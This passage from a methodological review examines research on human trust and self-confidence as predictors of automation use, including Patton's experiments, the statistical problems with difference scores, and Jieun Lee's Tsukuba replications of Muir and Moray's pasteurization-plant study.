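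In Patton's third experiment, the second of her two with hostile ships, trust minus self-confidence had a correlation of 0.32 with use, higher than the review's average for trust. That still leaves nine-tenths of the variation in use unexplained. The correlation also comes from blocks with different numbers of ships, so it combines differences between people with the effect of making the task harder.

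### The case against subtracting the ratings

Patton cites two psychologists, Cronbach (1958) and Edwards (1994), for the argument that difference scores are a poor form of measurement. One part of the argument is about noise. The reliability of a rating is the share of its variance that reflects real differences and not error. If trust and self-confidence vary equally, and their errors are unrelated, the reliability of the difference between them is

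$$r_D = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}(r_T + r_S) - r_{TS}}{1 - r_{TS}}$$

where $r_T$ and $r_S$ are the reliabilities of the two ratings and $r_{TS}$ is the correlation between them. Subtraction cancels whatever the ratings have in common, which is real, and keeps the errors in both. The more closely the ratings are related, the noisier their difference becomes.

| Average reliability of the two ratings | Reliability of the difference if they correlate at 0.2 | If they correlate at 0.6 |
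|---|---|---|
| 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.25 |

In the worst of these cases, three-quarters of the variance in the difference score is measurement error. If the true correlation between the difference and automation use were 0.5, a researcher would expect to observe only 0.25.

Patton's data appear to be close to the best case, so noise from subtraction was probably not a serious problem in her experiment. Her trust questionnaire had an internal consistency of 0.87, meaning that people answered its questions in much the same way. Her single question about self-confidence correlated at 0.89 with a question about self-efficacy, which would be very unlikely if either were very noisy. That correlation also suggests that people treat the two ideas as the same thing when the questions concern one specific task. If trust and self-confidence varied about equally, her three correlations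 with use imply that trust and self-confidence correlated at only about 0.2. People answered all these questions in one sitting, however, so the figures don't capture any error that comes from a passing mood.

The other part of the argument is harder to dismiss. Subtracting self-confidence from trust assumes that one more point of trust raises use by exactly as much as one more point of self-confidence lowers it. But if use depended entirely on self-confidence, and trust were unrelated to both, the difference score would still correlate with use at 0.71, because self-confidence supplies half of the score's variance. Reporting only that correlation would therefore seem to confirm the rule.

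The remedy is to let the data choose the weights:

$$U = c + b_T\,T - b_S\,S$$

The difference score is the special case in which $b_T$ equals $b_S$, so we can test whether requiring equal weights worsens the fit. The correlations in Patton's third experiment imply that letting the weights differ would explain about 11% of the variation, compared with 10% for the difference score. Self-confidence would get roughly 1.7 times the weight of trust. In her regression on all four ratings, the weights were closer, at 0.53 and 0.39, and the difference between them could be due to chance. Equal weights are therefore a reasonable approximation for these data, but the data are also compatible with quite unequal weights.

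Another of Patton's results fits subtraction less well. When she allowed the effect of trust to depend on self-confidence, each extra point of self-confidence weakened the effect of trust (p < 0.01). People who were sure they could find the ship themselves seem to have cared less about how good the aid was. A difference score can't represent this, because it gives a point of trust the same value for everyone. Whether the effect of trust depends on self-confidence remains open, because Colombatto and colleagues found no such pattern when people decided whether to ask for an AI's plan, and the doubts about the p-values in Patton's other regressions apply here too.

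### Asking people to compare directly

Subtracting one rating from the other can also mislead if the two don't share a scale, a problem that Patton's warehouse experiment raised. This matters less when researchers follow one person over time, because a constant mismatch doesn't affect when her difference score rises and falls. It can still distort comparisons between people.

Patton tried to avoid both the noise and the mismatch by having people make the comparison themselves. They rated their agreement with two statements, "The automation is better than me at this task" and "I am better ...". She reversed the second rating and averaged the two. The average correlated with use at 0.24, so it explained less than 6% of the variation in use, which is less than the difference score explained.

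This counts slightly against the rule, because if people choose by comparing the machine with themselves, a question about that comparison should predict their choices at least as well as two separate ratings do. Unreliable answers don't explain this well, since the two questions correlated at 0.79, which implies a reliability of about 0.88 for their average. The gap between 0.24 and 0.32 may be chance. But if mismatched scales or noise from subtracting the ratings had hidden a strong effect, the direct questions should have revealed it, and they didn't. Perhaps the separate ratings also reflect influences on use other than judgements of ability, such as how comfortable people feel with the aid.

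### Ratings that come after the choice

Patton's participants rated their trust and self-confidence after choosing, so the direction of cause is uncertain. She mentions the engineer Thomas Sheridan's 1989 suggestion that relying on automation may increase trust in it, because people want to trust what they depend on. More simply, using the aid could increase trust because only people who switch it on get to see it succeed.

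Even a modest effect of use on trust could produce correlations as large as the ones researchers have found. If half of a group switched an aid on for reasons unrelated to trust, and using it raised their later trust ratings by half a standard deviation, trust and use would correlate at 0.24 even though trust influenced no one's choice.

The original experiments may have the same weakness. In Lee and Moray's 1992 experiment, operators rated their trust after each trial. If Lee collected his later ratings in the same way, the trust and self-confidence ratings that his model uses to explain behaviour on a trial were made after that behaviour. Ratings from the previous trial would come before the behaviour, but they couldn't reflect a pump failure in the middle of the current trial, and the operator may respond to that failure long before she gives her next rating.

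Asking for the ratings first may influence the choice. An experimenter could measure that effect by asking a random half of participants before the choice and the other half after. In Biswas and colleagues' delegation experiment, ratings given before each decision predicted it, which is the best evidence so far that the ratings don't merely follow the choice.

### Repeating the pasteurization task

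Jieun Lee rebuilt Muir and Moray's plant at the University of Tsukuba in Japan and repeated their task twice, as reported in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (2020). Operators had to heat milk to between 70 and 85 degrees Celsius. Hotter milk burned, and cooler milk recirculated. Operators always set the heating by hand but could run the pump manually or automatically. The plant had nine versions, which combined three kinds of pump response (accurate, 10% too strong or with random errors) with three kinds of pump display (accurate, 10% too high or randomly wrong).

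Twelve male students took part in the first experiment and ran each version four times. Twelve engineering students, half of them women, took part in the second and ran each version once. After excluding students whose plants crashed, Jieun Lee analysed nine students in the first experiment and ten in the second.

Trust and time in automatic control correlated at 0.31 in the first experiment and at 0.09 in the second. The first correlation was highly significant and the second was not, but both calculations treat every run as if it came from a different person. The first uses 324 runs by nine people. With only nine independent observations, a correlation of 0.31 would have a p-value of about 0.4. The correct p-value is somewhere between the original one and 0.4. It is probably closer to 0.4, because three of the nine operators used only manual control and three used only automatic, so their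 runs can't show whether a change in trust would change what they do.

The nine versions of the plant allow a better comparison because every operator ran all of them. In the first experiment, average trust in the pump fell from 83 out of 100 with an accurate display to 75 with a randomly wrong one, and time in automatic fell from 65% to 63%. In the second, trust fell from 84 to 75 and time in automatic from 30% to 26%. Both changes in use were in the expected direction but very small. The rule might not predict a large change here, because a misleading display also makes it harder to run the pump by hand. However, self-confidence, which was measured only in the second experiment, did not change significantly between versions.

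That experiment also comes closest to repeating the test of trust against self-confidence. Operators spent 31% of the time in automatic in the 33 runs where they rated their trust above their self-confidence, and 25% in the 49 runs where they rated it below. The difference is in the predicted direction, but under the switching-point version of the rule the figures should have been close to 100% and zero.

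The wording of the self-confidence question may have made the result less clear. Jieun Lee asked operators how confident they were in "controlling the pump system" but didn't specify manual control, so an operator who had just run the pump in automatic could reasonably have rated how well she and the controller ran it together. This would help explain why trust and self-confidence correlated at 0.59, and why some of the women reported high self-confidence while using the automation.

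Overall use of the automation differed a great deal between experiments. Muir and Moray's operators had the pump in automatic 12% of the time, and operators in the two Tsukuba experiments used automatic 64% and 27% of the time. Average trust was about 80 in both Tsukuba groups, so trust can't explain why one group apparently used the automation more than twice as much as the other. Jieun Lee reports a t of 32 for that difference. But her test compared nine averages from one experiment with nine from the other, one for each version of the plant, and the same few operators produced all nine averages in each experiment. Comparing the operators themselves gives a t of about 1.8 and a p-value near 0.09. So many operators stayed in a single mode that two or three with different habits could account for most of the gap.

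She suggests that people now use automatic control more than Muir and Moray's operators did because they have grown up surrounded by automation. That is possible, but the original operators, unlike hers, could also earn a bonus, and the two groups had different cultural backgrounds.

*Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*, an entry in FORRT's online atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat Muir and Moray's study and classes it as failed. The failure chiefly concerns how trust develops. In the original, operators' overall trust in the pump depended at first mainly on faith (the expectation that it would cope with future situations), then on how dependable they found it, and finally on how predictable they found it. In the replication, by Jieun Lee, dependability was the best predictor of trust at nearly every stage. The failed replication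 is therefore not evidence against the link between trust and use, which was weakly positive in one of Lee's experiments and close to zero in the other.

Neither Tsukuba experiment fitted John Lee's model to its data, so his own third experiment remains a closer replication than either. A new test would need operators who switch between automatic and manual control often enough for their choices to vary. It would also need to collect ratings of their trust in the automation and their confidence in manual control before each trial, and compare the model's fit with and without those ratings.
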